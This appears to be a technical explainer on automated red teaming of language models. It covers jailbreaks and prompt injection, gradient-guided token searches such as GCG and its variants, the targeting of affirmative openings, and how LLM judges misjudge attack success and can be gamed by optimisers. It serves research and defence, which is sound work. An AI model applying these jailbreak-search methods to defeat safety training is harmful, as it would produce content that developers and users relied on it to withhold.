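# Search Algorithms for Automated Red Teaming of Language Models

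## Background: finding model failures by search

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before anyone else does. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, fails when it does something its developer meant to prevent, such as leaking private data. An input that causes a failure is a *failure-inducing input*, and the model under test is the *target model*.

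People can search by hand for inputs that make a model fail. Anthropic released 38,961 human-written attacks with its paper *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). But human testers are expensive, and they try only what occurs to them. Automated red teaming uses a program instead, and one productive approach is to have the program run a search. It proposes an input, measures how close the input comes to causing a failure, keeps the best candidates and tries again.

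### From tokens to probabilities

A language model reads and writes text as *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or symbols from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The model converts each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers learned in training. It then processes the embeddings through many layers of arithmetic to compute a score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

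The result is a probability for each possible next token given all the tokens so far, written p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). To produce a reply, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again.

The probability of a longer string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Suppose a toy model assigns a probability of 0.2 to "Purple" as the first token of its reply, and 0.5 to a full stop after it. The two-token reply then has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Searches usually use the negative logarithm of this probability, called the *target-string loss*, which is 2.3 here and falls towards zero as the string's probability approaches 1.

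In a chatbot, the user controls only part of the token sequence that the model reads. The software puts the developer's instructions first and places markers around each turn of the conversation. A realistic search should change only the tokens that an attacker could change.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A *jailbreak* is a user input that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. As a harmless example, a developer might train a model never to write the word "purple". A user would jailbreak the model by asking what red and blue make, in a wording that gets the answer "purple".

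In a *prompt injection*, a third party hides an instruction in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert the model from the user's task. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a recipe page where a stranger has planted a line telling the model to reply only with "banana". The injection works if the model does so. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) note in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that this kind of attacker may face tighter constraints than a jailbreaker. A jailbreaker has no need for stealth, whereas a third party is tampering with material that belongs to someone else's task.

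### Why safety training leaves failures behind

Developers first train a model to predict text from an enormous collection, then to follow instructions, and then to refuse certain requests. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why refusal training leaves gaps. The first is *competing objectives*. Training also rewards the model for following instructions and continuing text plausibly, and an attacker can write a request that puts those aims in conflict with refusal. The second is *mismatched generalisation*. Safety training covers a much narrower range of inputs than the original training, so the model can understand some kinds of input on which it never learned to refuse. Attacks built on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts the researchers tried against GPT-4 and other leading models of the time. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement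 Learning Alignment* (2026) describes the second problem as overfitting, in which a model trained on limited data learns the patterns of the attacks in that data and misses unfamiliar ones.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that safety training often changes a model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of its output, which is enough to start a refusal. If something gets the model past those tokens without a refusal, little prevents it from completing a harmful reply.

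The "purple" example comes from *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024), which shows how wide the gap can be. The researchers chose the rule because nobody could dispute what counts as breaking it. They trained three small open models to avoid the word, and on ordinary test questions the best version of each avoided it every time. They then searched for a *suffix*, a run of tokens added after the question. With these suffixes, the trained models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time. Training had made the failures harder to find but had not removed them. For one model, the suffix grew from 20 tokens to at least 100.

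Large commercial models now resist jailbreaks better, though unevenly. By December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found universal jailbreaks, techniques that work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But finding them was taking experts longer for some models. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI reported finding no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300.

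### The search problem

Let V be the vocabulary and k the number of positions the search may fill. The task is to choose a sequence x of k tokens from V that minimises a score L(x), where a lower score means the model is closer to failing. For example, x might be a suffix and L the target-string loss for the reply "purple".

*TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), a software library for such searches, states the problem more generally. The sequence can appear anywhere in a fixed template. The score can be a sum over many templates, so that one sequence has to work on all of them, and the tester can restrict which sequences are allowed, for instance by length. Researchers use the same formulation to plant passages in search engine results or to recover the prompt behind a generated image.

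Enumerating every sequence of 20 tokens is impossible because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, of them. A machine that had tested a trillion sequences a second since the beginning of the universe would have covered about one in 10⁶⁴.

But size alone does not make the problem hard. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image has more than 10^360,000 possible versions, yet for over a decade programs have easily found images that make models fail. This is possible because brightness is nearly continuous, so a program can use the *gradient*, a list of the rates at which the score changes as each input number changes. The gradient shows which way to change each pixel to improve the score. The program changes all the pixels slightly, which improves the score slightly, and then repeats the process.

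Tokens can't be changed in such small steps. Token 4,001 is not a slightly larger version of token 4,000, and a point halfway between two embeddings is normally not the embedding of any token. Each change swaps one whole token for another, and the benefit of one swap can depend on another. In a toy example, the request to the model is "Name a colour", the target reply is "purple", and the search can fill each of two positions with "and", "red" or "blue". The table below shows invented losses for each choice of first token (rows) and second token (columns).

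| | and | red | blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **and** | 3.9 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| **red** | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0.7 |
| **blue** | 4.6 | 0.7 | 4.6 |

"Red" alone makes the model more likely to answer "red", and "blue" alone makes it more likely to answer "blue". Only the pair makes "purple" more likely. A search that starts from "and and", changes one token at a time and accepts only improvements will therefore never leave its starting point, even though a far better sequence is two swaps away. A tester can find the best of nine sequences by reading the table, but 10⁹⁴ sequences are too many to list.

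Carlini and colleagues measured how much this matters. They tried to make Vicuna, an open chatbot that its developers had trained to avoid toxic replies, begin its answer with a toxic phrase. When they searched over text and could alter 30 tokens, the best method succeeded 8% of the time. When they altered an image fed to Mini GPT-4, which joins an image reader to Vicuna, they succeeded every time. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since they put no real limit on how far the image could change, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

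Text attacks also have no agreed limit on how much the input may change. Researchers who attack image classifiers commonly allow each pixel to change by at most 8 parts in 255, so that the picture still looks the same. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that no similar limit makes sense for jailbreaks, because a harmful reply is a failure whatever the input looked like. Success is also harder to score than in image classification, where a label can be checked against the correct one, because "harmful" has no formal definition that a program could optimise directly.

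### Propose, score, select, update

The search methods differ a good deal in detail but share a loop of four steps, which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, set out:

1. **Propose** new candidate inputs, for example by swapping tokens in an existing one.
2. **Score** each candidate by running the target model.
3. **Select** the candidates worth keeping.
4. **Update** the state of the search, such as the current suffix or the pool of candidates, and go round again.

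In the toy example, the program proposes the four sequences that differ from "and and" by one token, and each has a loss of 4.6. If it keeps only sequences with a loss below 3.9, it is stuck. If it also keeps "red and" for another round, the next proposals include "red blue", which has a loss of 0.7. Much of search design consists of choices like this one, because every extra candidate requires at least one *query*, an input sent to the target model for a response or a score.

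### What access allows

How a program can carry out the first two steps depends on the tester's access to the model. With *white-box* access, the tester has the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and can compute gradients. With *black-box* access, the tester has neither weights nor gradients, and receives either token probabilities or only the text of the reply.

| Access | What each query returns | How the search can choose its next input |
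|---|---|---|
| Gradients (white-box) | Everything inside the model | Estimate the effect of every single-token swap at once, then test the most promising |
| Token probabilities (black-box) | The reply and the probabilities behind it | Try changes and compare their losses |
| Replies only (black-box) | Text | Grade the replies, or have an *attacker LLM* (a language model that writes the inputs) read them and revise |

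A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has almost a million neighbours that differ in one token, and testing them all would take one query each for a single step of the search. With gradients, one forward and one backward pass through the model give a rough estimate of how much each change would help, so the program can test only a few hundred. With probabilities alone, it has no such estimate, but it can still tell whether a change helped, even while the model keeps refusing. With replies only, a refusal that was nearly a success may look like any other refusal. Nasr and colleagues observe that a yes-or-no score essentially turns the search into random guessing, so methods at this level need some graded judgement of the text.

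A tester who holds a model's weights can therefore run any search in the table, but a tester who sees only its replies cannot run a gradient search on that model. Ben-Tov and Sharif's library raises an error before the search begins if a gradient method is paired with a model that exposes no gradients. Both gradient and gradient-free methods are in regular use. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) counts 14 of 37 attack papers as using optimisation; six of the 14 require gradients and eight do not.

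### From text classifiers to chatbots

Gradient search over text is older than today's chatbots. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) attacked a character-level classifier that sorted news stories into four subjects. They represented each character as a row of zeros with a single one marking its place in the alphabet, and used backpropagation to compute the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to every entry in that row. Subtracting the current character's gradient from a possible replacement's gave an estimate of how the swap would change the error, without running the classifier on the altered text. In one story about the anniversary of a South African township, changing the last letter of "mood" moved the classifier from 57% confidence in "World" to 95% confidence in "Sci/Tech". By combining several swaps, the method produced confident errors on more than 90% of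 the stories tested.

Those attacks succeeded if the model chose a wrong label out of four, whereas a chatbot can fail in many ways. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) looked for failures that ordinary users might encounter, which strings of odd characters would not reveal. They used one language model to write questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier to detect offensive replies. The method did not need the chatbot's gradients. Of half a million questions, 18,444 (3.7%) drew offensive replies.

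That first version only sampled questions. When the researchers used the classifier's scores to train the question-writer, the success rate passed 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible" because the program kept reusing one theme that worked. A high success rate can therefore come from many different failures or from the same failure found repeatedly.

By the middle of 2023, programs could mislead classifiers and find offensive replies in bulk, but they could not reliably force a chosen reply from a model trained to refuse. The 8% that Carlini and colleagues reported in June of that year could mean either that Vicuna was robust or that the searches were weak. To find out which, the researchers built tasks with known solutions. Using GPT-2, a small older model with no safety training, they tried up to a million sequences per task by brute force until they found one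 that produced a rare token. They then tested whether two leading search methods could find that sequence or any other that worked. ARCA solved 11.1% of the tasks and GBDA solved 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens to alter, ARCA solved only 30.6%. Because the searches missed solutions that existed on an easier model, their failure on Vicuna was poor evidence that Vicuna was safe. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search would break such models.

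In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced greedy coordinate gradient, a descendant of HotFlip, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It made Vicuna produce the exact target string in 88 of 100 tests, while GBDA succeeded in none. But in 2025, Rando and colleagues judged that manual attacks were still better than automated ones at finding the worst inputs, partly because tactics such as persuasion over several turns are hard to express as a score.

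## Defining the failure and scoring attempts

A search works by improving a score, so a tester first has to decide what counts as a failure and then choose a score that tracks how close the model is to one. What counts as a failure is obvious under the "purple" rule, but not for harmful requests. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reread ten requests that an earlier team had classed as forbidden political activity. They found that only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two broke no rule. A model that answers those two has not failed, even if the search gives its reply a high score.

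### The target-string loss

Gradient searches usually optimise the target-string loss. If x is the input and y₁, …, y_H are the tokens of the target string, the loss is

L(x) = −[ln p(y₁ | x) + ln p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln p(y_H | x, y₁, …, y_{H−1})]

Suppose the target is "Sure, purple", which a toy model splits into three tokens: "Sure", a comma and "purple". The model assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, each given the tokens before it. The whole string therefore has a probability of 0.01, and the loss is 0.69 + 1.61 + 2.30, or about 4.6. Doubling any one of the three probabilities lowers the loss by 0.69, so raising "Sure" from 0.5 to 1 reduces it as much as raising "purple" from 0.1 to 0.2, although only "purple" breaks the rule.

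For a harmful request, Zou and colleagues used an affirmative opening as the target, consisting of "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request. They expected that a model which had begun this way would probably carry on and comply, which fits the evidence that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a reply. The restatement is there because a suffix could make "Sure" alone likely without getting the model to comply, for example by telling it to forget the request and tell a joke. They decided against using a complete harmful answer as the target because it singles out one answer where many would count, and because it ties the search to one request.

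The definition of success can matter as much as the search. In Zou and colleagues' tests, an older gradient method called AutoPrompt got Vicuna to produce an exact target string 25% of the time. On a separate set of requests, where any reasonable attempt to comply counted, it succeeded 95% of the time.

### Where the affirmative opening misleads

A model can begin its reply with the opening an attack targets and still not comply. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) show a suffix that gave Google's Gemma 1.1 7B a more than 60% chance of starting with the target opening, but the model then completed the reply harmlessly.

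In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) measured how common this is. They ran 800 attacks on four models with the usual affirmative target, labelled every reply by hand, and found that roughly 90% of the attacks failed. Attacks that reached a lower loss met fewer outright refusals but more replies that were incomplete, off-topic or sarcastic, so the failure rate stayed above 80%. To rule out a weak search as the cause, they wrote the opening into the model's reply themselves, which has the same effect as driving the loss to zero, but the success rate hardly improved.

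The opposite error is to miss a model that would comply in other words. Llama 3 usually starts its answers with "Here", so a search for "Sure, here" targets an opening the model is less likely to produce. When Zhu and colleagues dropped "Sure" from the target, the search reached lower losses and succeeded more often. They then chose openings for each model that it was already fairly likely to produce and that usually led to a full answer. This raised the success rate of greedy coordinate gradient on Llama 3 from 16% to 70%. A tester who had used only the standard opening would have thought the model far safer than it was. Geisler and colleagues also saw models refuse in their first sentences and then give the answer, which no affirmative opening would capture.

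### Scoring the reply instead

The alternative is to score what the model writes. An LLM judge can read the request and the reply and give a grade, say from 1 to 10. A classifier trained on labelled replies can estimate the probability that the reply is harmful. Both need only the text of the model's reply, so they work with even the most limited black-box access.

Grades give a search much less guidance when the model flatly refuses, because all flat refusals get the lowest grade. A classifier's probability is also less finely graded than it looks. Geisler and colleagues found that scores from the classifier in HarmBench, a public set of jailbreak tests, were nearly always close to 0 or 1.

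Geisler and colleagues tried to combine reply scores with the finer guidance of token probabilities, in an objective that has no fixed target string. They look for the input x that maximises the average score R(y) over the replies y that the model would give:

maximise E[R(y)], with y drawn from p(y | x)

If R is an accurate probability of harm, this average is the probability that x leads to a harmful reply. The method samples a few replies and weights each by its score minus the average score of the others. It then looks for an input that makes positively weighted replies more likely and negatively weighted ones less likely. In a toy run, "It's purple" scores 1 and "I can't say" scores 0, so their weights are +1 and −1. The target-string loss is a special case in which the only reply sampled is the target, with a score of 1.

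If both toy replies are refusals, both weights are zero and the search has no direction. To fix this, the researchers count an imaginary extra reply with a score of 0.1 in the average, which makes both weights slightly negative (−0.05) and pushes the model away from its current refusals. They also include an affirmative opening among the samples, so the fixed string still serves as a hint. On Llama 3 8B, using the new objective in greedy coordinate gradient raised the success rate from 35% to 73%.

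| Objective | Access needed to the target model | Guidance when every reply so far is a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Target-string loss | Probabilities of the target tokens; gradients for a gradient search | Plenty, though it may lead to an opening with no compliance behind it |
| LLM judge's grade | Replies only | Little, unless the grades separate near misses from flat refusals |
| Classifier's probability | Replies only | Little, because most scores sit near 0 |
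| Average score over sampled replies | Replies and their probabilities; gradients in Geisler and colleagues' version | Some, from the affirmative hint and the push away from refusals |

### How judges go wrong

The simplest automated judge checks each reply against a list of refusal phrases and counts it as a success if it contains none of them. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared this rule and several LLM judges with human ratings of 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overrated the replies by 0.48 on average. Many replies were "empty" jailbreaks, in which the model didn't refuse but wrote nothing useful. One published attack translated requests into Scots Gaelic and reportedly worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce it, the outputs were generally vacuous or incoherent.

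Their own judge, StrongREJECT, asks an LLM whether the reply refused and how specific and convincing it was:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A reply that does not refuse and is rated 1 for specific and 0.5 for convincing scores 0.75. On the human-rated replies, this judge's scores were only 0.01 too high on average.

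That accuracy has not carried over to newer models and attacks. Zhu and colleagues found StrongREJECT the most accurate of three existing judges, but on Gemma 2 the judges' estimates of the success rate were as high as nearly 40% when the true rate was 10%. Newer models more often begin to comply but then give a useless answer, and judges developed on older models' replies handle those cases badly.

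*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a larger audit, collected human labels for 6,642 replies that a version of StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people judged only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. (The text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless, but the spread of ratings fits the counts.) On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did only slightly better than chance. This measures their accuracy on doubtful replies, which largely decide a red-teaming result, because the sample contained none of the plain refusals that judges recognise easily. Adding judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

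Judges can also miss failures. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight LLM judges sort the same 900 replies into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. The share they marked as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On a second set of 900, Llama 3.1 8B marked none as compliance, yet it agreed with the reference judge on 78% of replies because most were obvious refusals. Small judges tended to label a harmful answer as evasive if it was presented as fiction or history. When people labelled small samples from the two sets, their estimates of compliance were 27% and 28%, well above the reference judge's 17% and 15% on the same items. Bin Safi proposes a free check, printing how often a judge used each label, which exposes a judge that never marks compliance even if its overall agreement rate is high.

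Judges' accuracy also varies by subject, and different judges make different kinds of mistakes. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found judges poor at spotting unsafe financial advice and better at spotting explicit harms such as violence. In *MultiBreak*'s (2026) tests, a GPT judge rarely marked harmless answers as unsafe but agreed poorly with people about some models' replies, while Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, marked many harmless answers as unsafe.

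Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect on a result. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real failures that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, two models each fail half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but it measures a failure rate of 60% for the first and 46% for the second. Those figures imply that the judge catches 90% of the first model's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless replies, while it catches 76% of the second model's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless replies. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors.

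### When the search learns the judge

A search makes these errors worse because it keeps whatever scores highest, including harmless replies that the judge mislabels as harmful. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, independently each time, there is a 95% chance of at least one false success after 300 harmless replies. Best-of-N, an attack that sends many randomly altered copies of a request, may make 10,000 attempts. In one comparison on Gemma 3 1B in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks shown before a correction for the judge's false alarms and the lowest after it.

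That happens even if the search never adapts to the judge. A search that optimises the judge's score can also learn which features raise it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case from outside jailbreaking, in which a program rewrote an AI system's prompt to improve its score from an LLM judge. The program learned to make the system open every explanation with a stock preamble full of terms that the judge scored highly. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0% with no gain in substance.

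This doesn't always happen. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) rewarded an attacker LLM with judges' scores and found no significant examples of it. Geisler and colleagues' result is harder to interpret because they used the same judge to guide their greedy coordinate gradient runs and to count the successes. They also tested the objective in another gradient method, using one HarmBench judge for the search and a different one for the count, and success on Llama 3 8B rose from 57% to 69%. So the improvement does not depend entirely on reusing a judge, though two judges from the same benchmark may make the same mistakes.

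The question matters most for Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*. They took three programs from DSPy, a software library for improving prompts for ordinary tasks, and used them to maximise harm instead. The programs rewrote the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to a model, using 150 harmful questions from two public collections. GPT-5.1 gave each reply a danger score from 0 to 1. The table shows the mean score before the search and after the most effective program.

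| Target model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.09 | 0.79 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.77 |

GPT-5.1 was the only judge of the rise, and it also supplied the score that the search maximised. The researchers left other judges to future work. They checked 25 randomly chosen replies by hand and agreed with the scores, but even perfect agreement on 25 replies is compatible with an error rate of about 11%. The sample was also spread over four models, each tested before and after three different programs, so there were fewer than two replies per combination on average. The researchers also don't make clear whether they measured the final scores on questions that the search had not used.

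The published examples show models moving from refusal to detailed harmful answers, so part of the rise is surely real. The size of that part is uncertain, partly because the judge's instructions allow a score above 0.6 for either practical help or a "clearly unaligned tone". A mean score of 0.79 also does not imply that 79% of replies were harmful. Ordinary users usually cannot edit the system prompt, so the result applies mainly to people who build products on these models.

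### Checking the final count

Checking results with a second judge takes little extra work because the replies already exist. *Red-TTT* (2026), whose method keeps training the attacker LLM during the attack, rescored its results with a model that had played no part in the search. Success rates fell under stricter judging, but the method still beat simple repeated sampling on every target model. Chouldechova and colleagues tested the effect of reusing the final judge during the search. They picked the most harmful-looking of many replies with either that judge or a separately trained scorer, and the separate scorer lowered the success rate only modestly. However, both were trained on the same kind of data, and a second judge cannot catch mistakes that it shares with the first.

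People therefore need to read some of the replies. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to make sure that none merely exploited the scoring. If there are too many to read, the tester can draw a random sample for each combination of model and search method, because error rates differ between them. The sample should include replies that the judge passed as harmless, or the tester will find false alarms but not missed failures. The tester can then use both error rates to estimate the true success rate as (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), which rearranges Chouldechova and colleagues' formula. This gives 50% for each of the two models in their example.

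*Held-out goals* are test requests that the search never used. They show whether a finding extends beyond the cases it was fitted to. Zou and colleagues searched for a single suffix on 25 harmful requests and then tried it on 100 others. Against Llama 2, it worked on 88% of the first group and 84% of the second, so it had hardly overfitted. The general-purpose attacker LLM's success rate fell from 85% on the kinds of goal it had trained on to 29% on new kinds, but its developers also changed the scoring method, so either change could explain the drop.

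## Gradient-guided token search

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues used to jailbreak Vicuna, is the best-known search that uses gradients to choose which token swaps to test. Most later gradient searches modify GCG and usually minimise the target-string loss.

### Gradients for tokens

Later methods apply HotFlip's approach to tokens. They write each token as a *one-hot vector*, a row of zeros with a single 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary. Multiplying this row by the model's table of embeddings gives the token's embedding. The input now consists of ordinary numbers, so a program can compute how fast the loss would change if any entry in the row rose slightly, including the entries for tokens other than the current one.

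Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faster-GCG*, write out the calculation. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at one position, and let e_v be the embedding of token v. The one-hot gradient's entry for v is the dot product g · e_v, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The estimated effect of replacing the current token a with v is

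ΔL ≈ g · (e_v − e_a) = g · e_v − g · e_a

This is the entry for the new token minus the entry for the old one. A forward pass runs the model on the input, and a backward pass then computes g at every position from the loss.

Suppose a toy model embeds token A as (1, 0), C as (0, 2) and D as (0, 1.25), and A currently fills a position where g is (0.4, −0.4). The entries are then 0.4 for A, −0.8 for C and −0.5 for D, so the estimated change in the loss is −1.2 for replacing A with C and −0.9 for replacing it with D.

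These are only estimates because g is the slope of the loss at A's embedding, and the slope can change between there and the embeddings of C and D. The formula keeps the first-order term of a Taylor expansion and drops the remainder, which can be large when the new embedding is far from the old one.

Li and colleagues took the tokens that the gradient rated best and compared the gradient's ranking of them with their ranking by actual change in loss. The agreement was 0.044, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The gradient's ordering within this shortlist was therefore nearly useless, though the gradient may still be good at picking the shortlist out of the whole vocabulary, which the comparison didn't test.

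### GCG step by step

GCG uses the gradient to draw up a shortlist and the exact loss to choose from it. With Zou and colleagues' settings, each step goes as follows:

1. Run the model forwards and backwards on the current 20-token suffix to get the one-hot gradient at every position.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative entries.
3. Build 512 candidates. For each one, pick a position at random and swap in a random token from that position's shortlist.
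4. Run the model on every candidate to compute its exact loss.
5. Make the candidate with the lowest loss the new suffix.

The shortlists contain 5,120 swaps in total, so each step tests at most a tenth of them. A run of 500 steps computes 256,000 losses.

Suppose the vocabulary is A, B, C and D, and the suffix "A B" has a loss of 3.0. The shortlist for each position is C and D, and the program tests all four swaps.

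| Swap | New suffix | Estimated change in loss | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 to C | C B | −1.2 | 3.1 |
| Position 1 to D | D B | −0.9 | 2.2 |
| Position 2 to C | A C | −0.7 | 2.6 |
| Position 2 to D | A D | −0.4 | 2.8 |

Accepting the swap with the best estimate without checking it would raise the loss from 3.0 to 3.1. GCG computes all four losses and moves to "D B", which has a loss of 2.2. A method that could change only position 2 would stop at 2.6.

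The published version of GCG moves to the best new candidate even if its loss is higher than the current suffix's. This gets it out of some dead ends, such as "and and" in the earlier colour example. But GCG keeps no record of the suffixes it has tried, so it can return to them. Li and colleagues found that about 6% of the suffixes it evaluated were repeats.

The same procedure can search for one suffix that works on many requests. The program sums the losses for all the requests. It also sums their gradients, first limiting the size of each so that no single request dominates. Zou and colleagues got better results by starting with one request and adding the next only when the suffix worked on all those so far. They also summed the losses over several models, hoping that the suffix would work on other models too.

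### AutoPrompt, GBDA and PEZ

AutoPrompt (2020) also uses the gradient to shortlist candidates and then computes their exact losses, but it picks a single position before testing and uses the whole batch there. In the toy step, it would have an even chance of picking position 2 and missing the best swap.

GBDA and PEZ are *continuous relaxations*, methods that search over continuous values and then convert the result into tokens. GBDA (2021) gives each position a probability for every token in the vocabulary and adjusts the probabilities by following the gradient. PEZ (2023) adjusts an embedding at each position. At every step, it finds the nearest real token, computes the gradient at that token's embedding and uses this gradient to update the adjustable embedding.

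Both methods can take small steps, but they must eventually convert the result to real tokens, which can undo the progress. Suppose a half-and-half mixture of A and D in position 1 of the toy suffix had a loss of 0.5. No token has that embedding, and the nearest real choices, "A B" and "D B", have losses of 3.0 and 2.2. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) describes this conversion as the bottleneck of continuous methods because it discards precision gained during optimisation.

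In 2023, Zou and colleagues compared the four methods on 100 harmful strings that the model had to reproduce exactly. The strings came from a collection that averaged 16 tokens per string. Each method chose all 20 tokens of the user message and ran for 500 steps. GCG and AutoPrompt each tested 512 candidates per step, while GBDA and PEZ each worked on 16 sequences at once and kept the best.

| Method | Vicuna 7B: strings forced | Vicuna 7B: mean loss | Llama 2 7B: strings forced | Llama 2 7B: mean loss |
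|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88% | 0.1 | 57% | 0.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 0.5 | 3% | 0.9 |
| PEZ | 0% | 2.3 | 0% | 4.5 |
| GBDA | 0% | 2.9 | 0% | 5.0 |

GCG and AutoPrompt ran the model equally often, so the large gap between them seems to come from GCG's ability to change any position. The settings may exaggerate the gap somewhat, because AutoPrompt would draw its batch of 512 candidates from one position's shortlist of only 256 tokens, which would produce many repeats.

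The gap was smaller when any reasonable attempt to comply with a request counted as a success. With a separate search for each request to Llama 2, GCG succeeded on 56% of requests and AutoPrompt on 45%. Yet the single suffix that GCG found by searching on 25 requests worked on 84% of new ones, so many of the failed separate searches had almost certainly missed a suffix that existed. Both models are small and date from 2023, so these percentages are weak evidence of how current models would fare.

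### Better swaps

*Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Jia, Pang and colleagues, 2024) modifies GCG to change several tokens per step instead of one. The modified program ranks the single-token swaps it has just tested by exact loss, then merges the best two, the best three and so on up to seven. It computes the loss of each merged suffix, because swaps that help separately may not help together. In the toy step, it would merge the two best swaps into "D C" and test that. On Llama 2, this change alone raised GCG's success rate from 54% to 72% and cut the average number of steps from 510 to 418.

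Li, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, also change several tokens at once, but they first narrow down the positions. Over 1,000 steps of GCG, they noticed that the winning swap usually replaced a token whose gradient entry was positive. This may be because the formula for the estimate subtracts the old token's entry from every estimate at its position, so a higher entry makes all the swaps there look better. GCG doesn't use this information because it picks positions at random and ranks tokens only within each position.

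Their method, MAGIC, considers only the positions with positive entries. In each candidate, it changes the square root of the number of these positions, so if there are nine, it changes three. It ran up to 1.5 times as fast as GCG and succeeded on 74% of requests to Llama 2. Jia and colleagues' merging strategy reached 72% in the same comparison, too small a difference to tell which is better.

Other changes deal with the ranking itself. The estimate for a swap depends on how well the move to the new embedding lines up with the direction that lowers the loss, and on how long the move is. In the toy model, C gets a better estimate than D only because it is further from A. The move to D lines up slightly better, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 against 0.95 for C, where 1 is perfect alignment. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore shortlists tokens by direction alone, then favours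 longer moves among the tokens on the shortlist.

Faster-GCG adds a penalty proportional to the length of the move. With a penalty of 1 per unit of distance, D would rank above C in the toy model. On real models, the penalty raised the agreement between predicted and actual rankings from 0.044 to 0.285, which is still low. Faster-GCG also picks higher-ranked tokens more often and never tests the same suffix twice. With 64 candidates a step, it scored 66.0% on Llama 2, about the same as GCG's 65.5% with 512.

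The ban on repeats was essential. Without it, the other two changes brought the score down to 42.2%, below the 58.2% that plain GCG reached with 64 candidates. A search that keeps favouring the same tokens presumably keeps returning to the same suffixes.

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) replaces GCG's backward pass with a linear regression that predicts the gradient from numbers the model computes partway through a forward pass. GCG uses the predicted gradient to propose swaps and still chooses among them by exact loss. On HarmBench requests to Llama 2, this version succeeded 19.4% of the time and ordinary GCG 17.2%, a difference within the margin of error. The modified version processed roughly 1.5 to 3 times as many requests per second.

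A rough prediction can be good enough because the exact check removes bad proposals. But the regression has to learn from real gradients, and it was fitted to a particular model and kind of request. It therefore speeds up white-box testing but doesn't extend it to models whose gradients the tester can't compute.

### Better runs

Searches usually put the optimised tokens after the request, mostly by convention. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) ran GCG on five models with the tokens either before or after each of 100 harmful requests.

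| Target model | Tokens before the request | Tokens after the request |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 10% | 11% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60% | 45% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35% | 40% |
| Vicuna 7B | 83% | 91% |
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 94% |

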